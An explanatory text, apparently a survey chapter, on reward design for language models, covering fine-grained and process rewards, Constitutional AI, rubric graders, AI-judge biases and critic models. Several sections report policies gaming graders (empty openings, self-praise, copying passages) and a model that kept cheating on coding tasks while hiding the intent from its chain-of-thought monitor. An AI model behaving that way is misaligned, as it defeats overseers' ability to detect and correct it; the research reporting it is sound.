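In Wu and colleagues' version of this example, a holistic reward model gives the answer −0.35, all of it at the final token. PPO compares rewards with the predictions of a second network, the value model, which estimates how much reward is still to come. With separate rewards, the false first sentence earns 1.0 less than the 0.8 a true one would have earned. This shortfall registers as soon as the sentence ends, and training makes its words less likely. With the holistic score, the negative reward comes only after a later, true sentence, so the value model has to learn from many examples that the earlier sentence lowered the score.

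### What the separate rewards achieved

An experiment on toxic language comes closest to isolating the effect of reward timing. Wu and colleagues trained GPT-2 to continue provocative prompts politely, using the toxicity detector Perspective as the reward model. One version rewarded the finished text for low toxicity. The other rewarded or penalized each sentence by how much it lowered or raised the toxicity score of the text so far. The sentence rewards add up to the whole-text reward apart from a constant, so both versions ranked finished texts identically.

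Before training, the average toxicity score was 0.192, taking the highest of four samples for each prompt. It fell to 0.130 with the holistic reward and to 0.081 with the sentence rewards, which also took fewer training steps and kept the text more fluent. However, Perspective supplied both the rewards and the final toxicity scores, so the experiment shows that sentence rewards lowered the detector's scores more efficiently. No people checked whether they agreed with those scores.

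For question answering, people compared the two methods' answers to 200 test questions. They rated the Fine-Grained RLHF answer better overall than the preference RLHF answer on 61 questions (30.5%), worse on 49 (24.5%) and equal on 90 (45%). That difference could easily be due to chance. On completeness alone, they preferred Fine-Grained RLHF in 39 comparisons and preference RLHF in 19, a difference less likely to be due to chance. Fine-Grained RLHF also made fewer factual and relevance errors. Preference RLHF reduced factual errors too, but it made answers less relevant than they were before training.

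Fine-Grained RLHF even gave more factual and complete answers than a model trained to imitate human-written answers to every training question, although those answers had cost far more to collect. Its advantage over preference RLHF is modest overall, but preference RLHF had been trained on the same kind of overall judgement that decided the comparison.

### When the rewards compete

The completeness and relevance rewards can conflict, because an answer can be complete by including everything in the passages and relevant by including very little. During training, the relevance reward rose quickly for 250 steps and then declined, while the completeness reward fell at first and then rose. Removing one reward at a time shows what behavior each one had limited. In the table, relevance is the share of sub-sentences that the relevance model accepts, and factuality is the share of sentences that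 the factuality model accepts.

| Rewards used in training | Relevance | Factuality | Completeness score | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 51% | 74% | 0.07 | 97 |
| All three | 52% | 83% | 0.27 | 102 |
| No relevance reward | 25% | 77% | 0.74 | 179 |
| No factuality reward | 72% | 64% | −0.18 | 78 |
| No completeness reward | 57% | 80% | 0.12 | 94 |

The policy copied long stretches of the passages when it was trained without the relevance reward. Without the factuality reward, its answers were direct but ignored the passages and contained made-up information.

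The copying is unsurprising given the formula. A true but irrelevant sentence receives +0.5 for factuality and −0.3 for relevance, a net gain of 0.2. Without the relevance reward, the gain is 0.5. The total also depends on the unit of judgement. If a comma splits the same sentence into two irrelevant sub-sentences, the relevance penalty doubles to 0.6 and the net reward falls to −0.1.

Small changes in the weights change the style of the answers. With the other weights fixed, Wu and colleagues got an average length of 75 with a relevance weight of 0.4, 99 with 0.3 and 110 with 0.2. The short answers were more relevant but less factual and less complete. Adjusting the weights can suit different users, as Wu and colleagues point out, but it also means that a developer decides how much each quality matters, which raters do implicitly when they compare whole answers. Wu and colleagues chose 0.3,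 0.5 and 0.3 because all three rewards rose during training with those weights, although no rater had said that a factual error matters more than an irrelevant clause.

The policies, GPT-2 large and T5-large, have fewer than a billion parameters each. Experiments on such models can show that raters give a more useful signal in the same amount of time when they locate the errors, and that rewards for different qualities conflict. Both effects follow from how the rewards work, so they should also appear in larger models, though perhaps to a different degree.

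The experiments can't show that people would mark errors as well in the output of a much stronger model. Wu and colleagues chose their 15 raters after reviewing about 70 qualification tests, and gave them a human-written reference answer and passages containing the evidence. The reward models may not work on another model's output either. Wu and colleagues chose not to score ChatGPT's answers with theirs because they had trained them on T5's mistakes. Each new task also needs its own error types, which take work to define. Later methods replace some of this work with written rules or checklists that an AI applies.

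### Rewarding the steps of a solution

In mathematics, the natural unit for feedback is a step of reasoning. Outcome supervision gives feedback only on whether the final answer is right, while process supervision gives feedback on each step. One model was given a problem about a man who goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time. Its solution for the number of masks he uses in two days included the statement "there are 2 days in a day" but reached the correct answer, 12, so outcome supervision would reward it in full.

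*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) reports the first thorough comparison of the two kinds of feedback on GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems. For process labels, people compared a model's solution with a reference solution and marked the first major mistake. Steps before the mistake counted as correct, and that step and all later ones counted as incorrect. This gave 9,856 step labels on 1,560 solutions. An outcome-supervised reward model learned to predict whether a solution would reach the right answer, and a process-supervised one learned to predict whether the steps so far were correct.

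Uesato and colleagues measured how often the final answer was wrong and how often solutions with a correct answer contained a mistake in the reasoning. Each system generated 96 solutions per problem, and either a majority vote or a reward model helped choose among them.

| Training of the 70-billion-parameter model | Solution chosen by | Wrong final answer | Faulty reasoning behind a right answer |
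|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for right final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitation of human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Reward for right final answers | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitation of human solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitation of human solutions | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Imitation, then training against outcome reward model | Outcome reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% |
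| Imitation, then training against process reward model | Process reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% |

The kind of supervision had little effect on the accuracy of final answers, but it did affect the quality of the reasoning. If only the answer matters, outcome labels are more efficient because they need a few tokens per problem, compared with hundreds for a written solution.

The low reasoning error under outcome reward models is surprising because those models were not trained on step labels. On a validation set, their predictions agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time and with the outcome labels they had trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that a model can recognize a correct step more easily than it can work out the answer to check it. They warn that this may be specific to mathematics, where wrong steps rarely lead to right answers. The reasoning error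 figures are also noisy. The best result, 3.4%, would be 0% if an error counted only when both annotators saw it and 6.8% if one was enough.

Outside mathematics, bad steps can help produce a highly rated outcome. For example, an assistant trained to maximize users' overall satisfaction might steer them towards wants that are easier to satisfy. If people instead rate each action on its merits, an action gets no reward for changing what users later want, so the assistant has no incentive to steer them. This only works if people understand the actions, and a persuasive step can mislead a rater just as a persuasive answer can. Uesato and colleagues also caution that written steps may differ from the computation that produced the answer.

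### A larger test on harder problems

In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) reached a stronger conclusion using a version of GPT-4 and the much harder problems in MATH. People labelled steps as positive, negative or neutral. The neutral label covered steps that were valid but unhelpful or subtly misleading. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions.

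Labellers stopped at the first mistake. This took about as much work as judging a whole solution without an answer key, since they would have to find a mistake to declare the solution wrong.

The process reward model scores a solution by multiplying the probabilities that each step is correct. Ten steps at 98% each give a score of 82%. If one of them drops to 20%, the score falls to 17%, so a single bad step gives an otherwise good solution a low score. Twenty steps at 98% give only 67%, so a sound but long solution can score lower than a shorter one.

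This model selected a correct answer for 78.2% of 500 test problems when choosing among as many as 1,860 solutions per problem. The outcome reward model did only slightly better than a majority vote, and it fell further behind the process model as the number of solutions increased. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 solutions per question, the process model scored 72.9%, the outcome model 63.8% and majority voting 61.3%.

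The large models had different training data, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of step labels. The outcome model was trained on about ten times as many solutions, sampled at random. The process model was trained on solutions labelled by people, mostly convincing failures that the current process model rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer. These were chosen because each was certain to contain a step the model had scored wrongly. Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a controlled comparison, using the large process model instead of people to provide the labels and training smaller reward models on identical solutions. Step labels gave better results than outcome labels at every amount of data. Selecting convincing failures made labelling about 2.6 times as efficient.

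The two studies used their reward models differently, so their results conflict less than they seem to. Lightman and colleagues had a more capable model, harder problems and about 80 times as many step labels, and any of these could explain why process supervision now improved final answers more than outcome supervision did. But they used their reward model only to choose among finished solutions. They didn't train the solution-writing model against it, so that model had no chance to over-optimize by learning to write bad steps that score well. Uesato and colleagues did train policies against their reward models, and those trained with the process reward model performed no better than those trained with the outcome reward model.

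### Step rewards in 2025 and 2026

Training on automatically checked outcomes has since become a standard way to improve reasoning, as *Stepwise Intrinsic Rewards for Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) notes. *Generating Data-Driven Reasoning Rubrics for Domain-Adaptive Reward Modeling* (2026) says rule-based checks played a critical part in the early reasoning models, but work only where answers can be verified and sometimes reject correct ones. Step-level reward models are also still used. According to *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026), they are now central to using extra computation when answering, for instance to choose among many attempts, and to working out which steps deserve credit. *VeriBound* (2026) lists versions for code that treat each function as a step, versions for problems with images, and versions that call external tools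 to check steps.

Human step labels have become less necessary. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes a common substitute, in which a model continues a partial solution several times and the latest step is scored by the share of continuations that reach the known answer. If six of eight continuations succeed, the step gets 0.75. This measures whether the solution can still succeed, which isn't quite the same as whether the step is correct, because a capable model may recover from an error and a weak one may fail after a correct step. *Stepwise Intrinsic Rewards* instead rewards a step for raising the policy's own probability of the known answer, and tests this on models with 3 and 7 billion parameters.

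Both methods need a reference answer. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) uses neither reference answers nor step labels, yet reports results on picking the best of eight solutions that are competitive with those of several models trained on human labels. *ScalePRM* (2025) also trains without ground truth and includes a version that writes out its reasoning before each verdict.

Uesato and colleagues found that outcome labels can teach a model to check steps, and *Inducing Process Supervision* reports a new form of this result. It trains a model to reason about a solution and then judge it, and rewards only correct judgments of the outcome. The model also gets better at checking individual steps.

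A step checker can accept a flawed solution or reject a sound one, and *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (2026) also counts placing the error at the wrong step as a failure. A policy can exploit a checker that accepts flawed steps, while a checker that rejects sound steps discourages good reasoning. Researchers also have to define a wrong step. The instructions for *Hard2Verify* (2025), a test of step checking on very difficult open-ended mathematics, count a step as wrong if it rests on an earlier error, even if the new reasoning is valid.

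*Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) ranks steps that a computer can execute and check above steps scored by a reward model, because the score is only a proxy. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models* cites a precaution used for code, which is to reward good reasoning only when the finished program is correct, so that steps that look good can't make up for a failed result. This precaution only works for tasks with a checkable result.

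### Dividing a task nobody can judge whole

A novel or a research paper has no answer key, and judging one properly takes hours of skilled work. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, proposed training AI systems to help with such judgements, a scheme they call recursive reward modeling. People first train an agent, $A_1$, on a task they can judge unaided. They then use $A_1$ to help them judge a more capable agent, $A_2$, on a harder task, use $A_2$ to help them judge $A_3$, and so on.

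To train an agent to write fantasy novels, for example, a person might use assistants that summarize the plot, check the grammar, trace how the characters develop and assess the prose. Each assistant has a narrower job than writing a novel, and most educated people could judge its work. The scheme relies on work being easier to evaluate than to produce at every level. With each added level, people do a smaller share of the evaluation and must trust the assistants with more of the detail.

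Leike and colleagues add that the division must be exhaustive, because an agent may do anything with a quality that nobody assesses. Fine-Grained RLHF later showed this on a small scale when its model began copying passages without the relevance reward. Leike and colleagues suggest having one agent propose how to divide an evaluation and another look for what the proposal leaves out. They leave open whether one agent's mistakes would cause larger mistakes in the next, or whether training could dampen them.

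Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) applied a simplified version at OpenAI in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*. A fixed procedure split each book into about 200 pieces, and a model based on GPT-3 summarized each one. The same model then summarized groups of 10 to 13 summaries, repeating this until one summary covered the book, usually after four rounds. People wrote example summaries and compared pairs of outputs for individual steps in this process, and the researchers used the comparisons to train a reward model in the usual way.

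Dividing the work saved raters a lot of time, because reading a whole book took more than 12 hours on average and summarizing it took another hour, over 50 times as long as one task from the tree. It also made errors easier to trace, since a person could follow a doubtful claim down the tree to the original text.

To test the result, two people read each of 40 popular books from 2020 and rated summaries of it. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 out of 7, as some human-written summaries did, and more than 15% scored 5. On average, the model's summaries were still clearly worse than those written by people. Many read like lists of events, and one summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* never mentioned his presidency.

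Whole-book summaries scored lower than the output of any single task in the tree, because errors from every level ended up in them. If each round kept 95% of what mattered, four rounds would keep 81%, or 66% if each round kept 90%. Raters judged a summary only against the text the model had been given. Above the lowest level, that text consisted of other summaries, so a summary that faithfully repeated an earlier mistake could earn a high rating.

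Some errors arose because the model saw a passage without its context. In *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for a character's hand for a dance, and the model, given only that passage, reported a marriage proposal. Information can also be lost even when no single summary is wrong. Small signs of growing resentment may each be too minor to include in a chapter summary, even if resentment is the theme of the book, and a clue in a mystery may look trivial until the last chapter.

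More training at the upper levels of the tree didn't help. Models trained only on the first branch did about as well on whole books as models trained on the full tree, and the last of the largest full-tree models was noticeably worse than its predecessor. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues could not fully explain this and did not rule out a bug. One likely contributor was that the upper levels received poor summaries as input, and raters agreed less when the input was incoherent. Two years before Fine-Grained RLHF, the team also had raters highlight the spans where errors occurred, but an exploratory attempt to use those marks as a starting point for reward models brought no improvement.

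They thought errors might build up less if raters could consult the original book whenever the summaries were confusing or contradictory. They left this for later work because GPT-3 could take in only 2,048 tokens at a time and the extra reading would have made the raters' task harder.

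## AI raters that grade against written rules

In ordinary RLHF, human raters largely set the standard for judging outputs as well as apply it. A developer can instead have people write the standard down as rules and have an AI rater apply them to hundreds of thousands of outputs. Changing what the policy learns may then take only an edit to a rule, where RLHF would need new human labels. But what the policy learns also depends on how the AI rater interprets the rules.

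### From a rule to a reward

An AI rater is usually a language model prompted with the user's request, one or two responses and a rule. The developer asks it which response follows the rule better, or whether a single response meets it. The rater's probabilities carry more information than its one-word answer. Suppose it gives the answer "A" a probability of 30% and "B" 10%, with the rest spread over other words. Dividing A's probability by the sum of the two gives a label of 0.75 in favour of A.

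Developers can train a reward model on such labels, as they would on human ones, and then stop using the AI rater. They can also use the rater's score directly as the reward during reinforcement learning. That requires a call to the rater for every response the policy generates, but it avoids the errors a reward model would add when imitating the rater. A simpler method, rejection sampling, skips reinforcement learning. The policy writes several responses to a prompt, a person or a model picks the best, and the developer fine-tunes the policy to imitate it (Patel, 2025, *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE*).

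### Constitutional AI: the supervised stage

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) set out to train a harmless assistant without any human labels of harm. They wrote 16 short principles for each of two training stages, which they called a constitution. They started with a model that had been trained with RLHF only to be helpful, so it would assist with almost any request.

When asked how to get into a neighbour's wifi, this model named an app that could do it. The researchers told it to identify what was harmful about its answer, and it wrote a critique about privacy and the law. They then told it to rewrite the answer, and the new version advised against breaking in. They ran four rounds of critique and revision on each harmful prompt, drawing a principle at random for each round. People had written 42,496 of the 182,831 prompts, and a model had written the rest. The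 researchers fine-tuned a pretrained model on all the revisions, along with the helpful model's answers to ordinary requests so that the new model would stay useful.

The first revision usually removed most of the harm. Many of the critiques were inaccurate or overstated, and large models did almost as well when they rewrote the answer without one. Bai and colleagues kept the critiques because they might make the model's reasoning more visible. Using more principles didn't raise the harmlessness scores, but the researchers believed it made the responses more varied, which gives the model a wider range to explore during reinforcement learning.

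### Constitutional AI: the reinforcement learning stage

The fine-tuned model then wrote two responses to each harmful prompt, and a separate pretrained model chose between them using a randomly selected principle. One principle was to choose the less harmful response, the one that a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would be more likely to give. The resulting 182,831 AI comparisons covered only harmlessness. The researchers combined them with 135,296 human comparisons on helpfulness, so people still supplied about 43% of the labels. They trained a single reward model on the combined data and then followed the usual RLHF procedure.

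Bai and colleagues used the AI rater's probabilities as labels and got much better results than with labels of 0 and 1. A label of 0.75 trains the reward model toward a reward gap of about 1.1, just as a 75% share of human votes does, while a label of 1 is never fitted exactly and always pushes the gap wider.

The researchers also let the rater reason step by step before choosing. This made it more accurate on test questions, but it usually stated its choice while reasoning, so the probabilities it then gave were close to 0% or 100%. The researchers limited them to between 40% and 60%, which means any one comparison supports a gap of at most about 0.4 between the two responses' reward scores. Without the limit, the policy learned to give more extreme responses.

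Crowdworkers then talked with pairs of models and picked the better response at each turn. They found the models trained on AI feedback more harmless than those trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness, and nearly as helpful. Letting the AI rater reason made the policy slightly more harmless and slightly less helpful. The older assistants often gave canned refusals to sensitive questions, while the new ones almost always engaged and explained their objections.

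It is hard to say how much of this gap came from the AI labels themselves. The human harmlessness labels came from an earlier project in which workers simply picked the less harmful response, which probably rewarded evasion. Crowdworkers in the final test were told to prefer an explained refusal to an evasive one when both were equally harmless, so the models trained on human labels had learned a different standard from the one used to judge them. Those models also started from a pretrained model, without the supervised stage. New human labels collected under the later instructions might have closed part of the gap.

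Here too, policies trained for too long became over-optimized. They scolded users or told them "you are valid, valued, and cared for" in response to most harmful prompts. The researchers reworded some principles to discourage accusatory and over-reactive responses. The behaviour seemed to improve, though they judged this only by reading samples.

### Rules applied during training

A broad principle leaves much to the AI rater's interpretation, and a reward model trained on the ratings loses more of the detail. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) instead describes using an AI grader during reinforcement learning to check narrow statements, such as that a response refuses, contains a short apology, or is judgemental towards the user. Written rules define which combination is ideal for each type of request. For example, the response should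 apologise and refuse without lecturing if the user asks for help with a serious crime, and should answer if the request is harmless.

The reward for a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is

$$R(x,y) = R_{\text{help}}(x,y) + \sum_i w_i\,\phi_i(x,y)$$

where $R_{\text{help}}$ is the score of a reward model trained only on helpfulness, $\phi_i$ is the probability the grader gives to statement $i$, and $w_i$ is its weight. Mu and colleagues fitted the weights to model-written responses ranked by the rules, aiming for a total reward at least 1 higher for the better response in each pair. If the helpfulness model gives 3 to a dangerous answer and 1 to a polite refusal, the rules have to add at least 3 more to the refusal than to the answer.

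Mu and colleagues labelled only 518 responses by hand, to tune the grader's prompts. In their evaluation, a policy trained on human safety labels gave no unsafe responses but refused about 15% of the requests it should have answered. The policy trained on rules made each kind of error about 3% of the time. On a score that counts the two errors equally, the policy trained on rules got 97.1 and the one trained on human labels got 91.7. A developer who considers one unsafe answer worse than five needless refusals would prefer the policy trained on human labels.

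OpenAI cautioned that the method suits behaviour with clear rules, and that essay quality, for instance, is much harder to capture this way.

### Rubrics for a single request

Rubric rewards extend the idea to tasks such as medical advice, where each request needs its own criteria. A common version of the formula is

$$R(x,y) = \frac{\sum_i w_i\, g_i(x,y)}{\sum_{i:\,w_i>0} w_i}$$

Here $g_i$ is 1 if the grader finds that criterion $i$ applies to the response and 0 if not. Criteria that describe faults have negative weights, and the denominator is the highest total a response can earn.

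Suppose a user who takes the blood thinner warfarin asks whether ibuprofen is safe for a headache. The weights and responses in this example are invented.

| Criterion | Weight | Response A | Response B | Response C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warns that the combination raises the risk of bleeding | 5 | yes | yes | no |
| Advises asking a doctor or pharmacist first | 3 | yes | yes | yes |
| Mentions a common alternative painkiller | 2 | no | yes | no |
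| Suggests stopping warfarin for a few days | −6 | no | yes | no |
| Reward | | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

Response B is the most complete and the most dangerous. It scores lower than A only because the rubric's author chose a large penalty for the last criterion. With a weight of −1 on that criterion, B would score 0.9 and training would favour it. C is a cautious, empty reply that could be given to any medical question, and it scores almost as well as B.

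*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model in this way on questions in medicine and science. A stronger model used a reference answer to write a rubric for each question, and labelled each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall. Grading each criterion separately and adding up the grades with fixed weights worked, but showing the grader the whole rubric and asking for one overall score worked better. This suggests that fixed weights miss something about how the criteria combine. With a single score, however, nobody can see which criterion produced the reward, so the method loses one of the attractions of a rubric.

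On HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical conversations, the best version of rubric-based training beat training on an overall score without a rubric by around 30% in relative terms. But HealthBench also uses an AI grader with rubrics, so a policy that learns to satisfy such graders should do well there whether or not a doctor would notice the improvement.

### What is left to people

Researchers, domain experts or models can write the rules. Bai and colleagues say they chose their principles ad hoc for research and think a larger group of stakeholders should redevelop them. For HealthBench, 262 physicians wrote more than 48,000 criteria for 5,000 conversations. Models can draft some of the criteria, as they did for Gunjal and colleagues, and *Generating Data-Driven Reasoning Rubrics* derives its rubrics from data. When models draft criteria from reference answers, the people who wrote those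 answers influence the criteria without wording them.

*LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026) lists 45 questions for anyone who uses a language model as a judge. The questions cover what the criteria miss, whose values they embed, whether the test cases include hard ones, and whether the concept is suitable for this kind of evaluation at all. Developers typically validate an AI judge by checking how well its scores match a reference, such as human labels, but Chehbouni and colleagues point out that this covers only one part of validity. The reference may itself be poor. In one project they cite, annotators who knew about gang-related activity disagreed strongly about posts with annotators who didn't. An AI rater tuned to match the second group would pass the check but still misread the posts.

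Auditing 500 random grades is enough to estimate a 5% error rate to within about two percentage points, but it is much less useful for finding a rare mistake that a policy might exploit. The audit may miss a wording that fools the grader because the policy hasn't learned it yet, so people need to repeat the audit as training proceeds. OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines recommended reviewing training datasets both manually and with AI agents, and tuning graders to penalize models that try to exploit their tests, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

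### Measured faults of AI raters

Many AI raters are swayed by the order of the responses. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, had models compare pairs of answers, then compare them again in the opposite order. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times in 65% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 46% and Claude v1 in 24%. The answers were deliberately close in quality, so these rates are lower than typical comparisons would give.

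To test whether AI judges prefer longer answers, the same researchers took answers containing a list and added a reworded copy of the list. GPT-3.5 and Claude v1 preferred the padded answer 91% of the time, and GPT-4 did so 9% of the time. Subtler padding also worked on GPT-4. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) had a GPT-4 judge compare a model's answers with a fixed set of answers from the same model. Telling the model to be more verbose raised its win rate from 50% to 64%, and telling it to be concise lowered it to 23%. A statistical correction that estimates the verdict for answers of equal length narrowed the range to 42–52%.

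Raters may also favour their own writing. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) found in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* that models scored their own summaries above others that people considered equally good. This preference grew as the researchers fine-tuned models to recognize their own text more reliably. In training, both responses often come from the policy, so a rater from the same model family can't favour one author over the other. It could still favour the response that reads more like its own prose, and so narrow the policy's style.

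These raters are all from 2023 and 2024, and the gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on padded lists shows how quickly results can change. The tests are still useful because a developer can run them on any new rater before training starts.

### Are people noisy and AI raters biased?

According to a popular rule of thumb, human labels are noisy with little bias, while AI labels are consistent but biased. If that were right, the choice between them would depend on how many labels the developer can afford. Suppose each person errs independently on 25% of items, and an AI rater errs on 10% and repeats those errors every time. One AI label is then more reliable than one human label. But a majority vote of ten people is wrong about 2% of the time, while asking the AI ten times leaves its error rate at 10%.

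Human raters' errors can be systematic. Constitutional AI and rule-based rewards were both responses to human labels that favored evasion and needless refusal. More workers with the same instructions would have produced more labels with the same bias. Raters also systematically prefer answers that agree with them and accept confident wrong answers when short of time.

AI raters are also not very consistent. Swapping the order of two responses can reverse a rater's judgement. Bai and colleagues got slightly better accuracy by averaging over five samples of a rater's reasoning, which would not have helped if every sample had led to the same judgement. Asking for a judgement in both orders and averaging the results cancels much of the effect of position but doubles the number of queries.

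Human and AI raters still differ in how their errors spread. A thousand human raters share some biases but not others, so a response that fools one may not fool the next. A single AI rater has the same blind spots every time it labels a response. This makes its biases more dangerous in training but also easier to study, since a developer can run the same test on it thousands of times and then reword a rule, which is harder to do with human raters.

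### Responses that satisfy the grader

In the warfarin example, suppose the grader misses the dangerous advice in a third of cases, at random. Response B then averages 0.6, still less than A. But if the grader always misses the advice when it is worded a particular way, a response with that wording scores a full 1, and reinforcement learning is good at finding such wordings.

Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) saw a mild form of this in *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*. Their policy learned to begin by praising the user's question and end by praising its own answer. Both behaviors earned reward without improving the answer, so the researchers had to add a rubric that penalized these behaviors.

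*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a worse case. Graders that only had to decide whether the policy's answer matched a reference answer often accepted responses containing only a colon or an opening phrase such as "Let's solve this problem step by step." In one training run, the policy collapsed into writing such short openings, which the grader kept rewarding. Training the grader on similar empty responses, marked as wrong, removed most of the weakness.

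That repair deals with a mistake in applying the rule, but a policy can also exploit what the rule leaves out. A response to the warfarin question could put the three useful sentences somewhere in two pages of general advice about painkillers and still earn a full 1, because no criterion concerns length or clarity. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) addresses such gaps by adding criteria during training. A model compares the current policy's responses with those of a reference policy and writes down differences that the rubric doesn't yet cover.

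### Keeping the policy's reasoning from the grader

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 29 September 2026, sets out initial guidelines for reinforcement learning. The Indian Express reports that one of them is that automated graders should not see a model's chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning many current models write before they answer. Access to this reasoning could help a grader catch cheating, since a model that plans to cheat sometimes writes the plan down, but the guideline is meant to keep models from learning to evade the separate monitors that read it. The rule applies to the reasoning of the model being trained, so an AI rater can still reason about its own verdict, as in Constitutional AI.

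A grader can score only what it can see. If it marks down a response because the reasoning mentions a shortcut, the policy can recover the reward by giving up the shortcut or by no longer mentioning it. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) report seeing the second outcome at OpenAI when they penalized a model for reasoning about cheating on programming tasks. After enough training, the model still cheated, but its reasoning no longer revealed the intention.

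A grader that doesn't see the policy's reasoning can't tell a sound result from one reached by a trick, unless the trick shows in the output or the actions. Withholding the reasoning also rules out the step-by-step rewards used in mathematics wherever the steps are the model's private reasoning. OpenAI accepts these drawbacks because it relies on monitoring elsewhere. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that a model that states its intention to cheat is easier to monitor than one that leaves it out, and that the company measures how easily its models can be monitored, both during training and before deployment.

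The separation is easy to break by accident. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that a technical error at Anthropic exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function. The error affected Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 and went unnoticed for a long time. An earlier error had exposed far fewer during the training of Opus 4.6.

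Even a perfect separation may not keep the reasoning informative. Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) report in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can both increase a model's control over the content of its chain of thought. Better pretraining also lets models solve more problems without writing out any reasoning. Both measures are imperfect proxies, but together they suggest that more capable models will be harder to monitor by reading their reasoning.

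## AI critics that point out errors to human raters

A critic is a model that writes criticism of an output to try to show a human rater errors they would have missed. The human still judges the output, whereas an AI rater judges it in their place.

### Critiques of summaries

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI (2022) trained models to summarize one aspect of a passage and to criticize such summaries. In one example, the passage described a quiet king who did all the work himself, and the summary placed the story in a medieval kingdom. The critique pointed out that the setting was a video game, because the passage ended by thanking "Minecraft Steve". The models learned by imitating what people had written, without reinforcement learning.

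The researchers then asked people to list every flaw they could find in a summary. Some worked alone, while others also saw eight critiques from the model, sorted by its estimate of how helpful each one was. They could copy any critique and edit the text. People who saw the critiques listed about 50% more flaws and took only slightly longer. They edited just 15% of the critiques they copied.

A longer list of flaws is weak evidence that the critiques helped if people are copying false complaints. To check this, Saunders and colleagues had some people write summaries that each contained a deliberate, well-hidden flaw, and record what the flaw was. The same people later reviewed the lists that others had made.

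| Deliberately misleading summaries | Without critiques | With critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Intended flaw found | 27% | 45% |
| Listed flaws that the summary's writer considered valid | 73% | 71% |
| Valid flaws listed per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |

The critiques therefore helped people find real flaws without making their lists much less accurate. Each rate in the first row has a margin of error of 5 points, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

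People who saw the critiques also rated model-written summaries lower, giving them an average of 4.9 out of 7 compared with 5.6 from people working alone, and found flaws in 78% of them instead of 54%. Nobody measured whether the lower ratings were more accurate. Most of the extra flaws were minor, and most were omissions. Saunders and colleagues had first tried to help people compare answers, which is what RLHF usually requires, but found that task harder to work with. The summaries were also easy to judge without help, taking a person only about 10 minutes each according to OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022).

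### Flaws a model can detect but not state

A model can detect that an answer is flawed without being able to describe the flaw in words that a person can check. For example, when asked whether a flawed summary contains a flaw, a model might give a 90% probability to "yes", but its critique might only complain about a harmless turn of phrase. The rater then has nothing to verify and must either trust the probability or ignore it.

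Saunders and colleagues found that models were better at detecting flaws in answers than at stating them, a difference they call the gap between discrimination and critique. They trained the same model for both tasks, so the gap could not be due to the critic being a less capable model. Larger models wrote better critiques of their own answers, even though those answers were harder to fault, but the researchers found no clear sign that the gap was closing as models grew. Critiques may therefore leave out problems that the critic could have detected, which would matter most if a model were trying to mislead its raters.

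The gap between the flaws a model can detect and those it can describe is difficult to measure. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained classifiers to detect whether someone had inserted a bug into code. In the 10% of cases where their largest classifier was most confidently wrong, critics still described the inserted bug about 54% of the time. A classifier can therefore miss flaws that a critic can describe, so its score doesn't set an upper limit on what a critic could report.

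### How OpenAI trained CriticGPT

The critic in that study was CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that reads a question and an answer and attaches comments to passages it quotes from the answer. In one example, a Python function was supposed to open files only from a directory called "/safedir", but it only checked whether the file's path began with those characters. CriticGPT pointed out that someone could get around the check by giving another directory a similar name, such as "/safedir2".

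McAleese and colleagues trained the critic with RLHF, so they needed people to judge critiques. That brings back the original difficulty, because a rater who can't find the bugs in a program can't easily tell whether a critique has missed one. The researchers got around this by having the raters put the bugs there. They hired contractors from the pool that rated ChatGPT's outputs, and most of the training data came from the following procedure:

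1. A contractor edits code written by ChatGPT to introduce a subtle bug, and describes the bug as if they had caught it in a review. They also run an existing critic on the code, aiming for a bug that it misses in at least one of three attempts.
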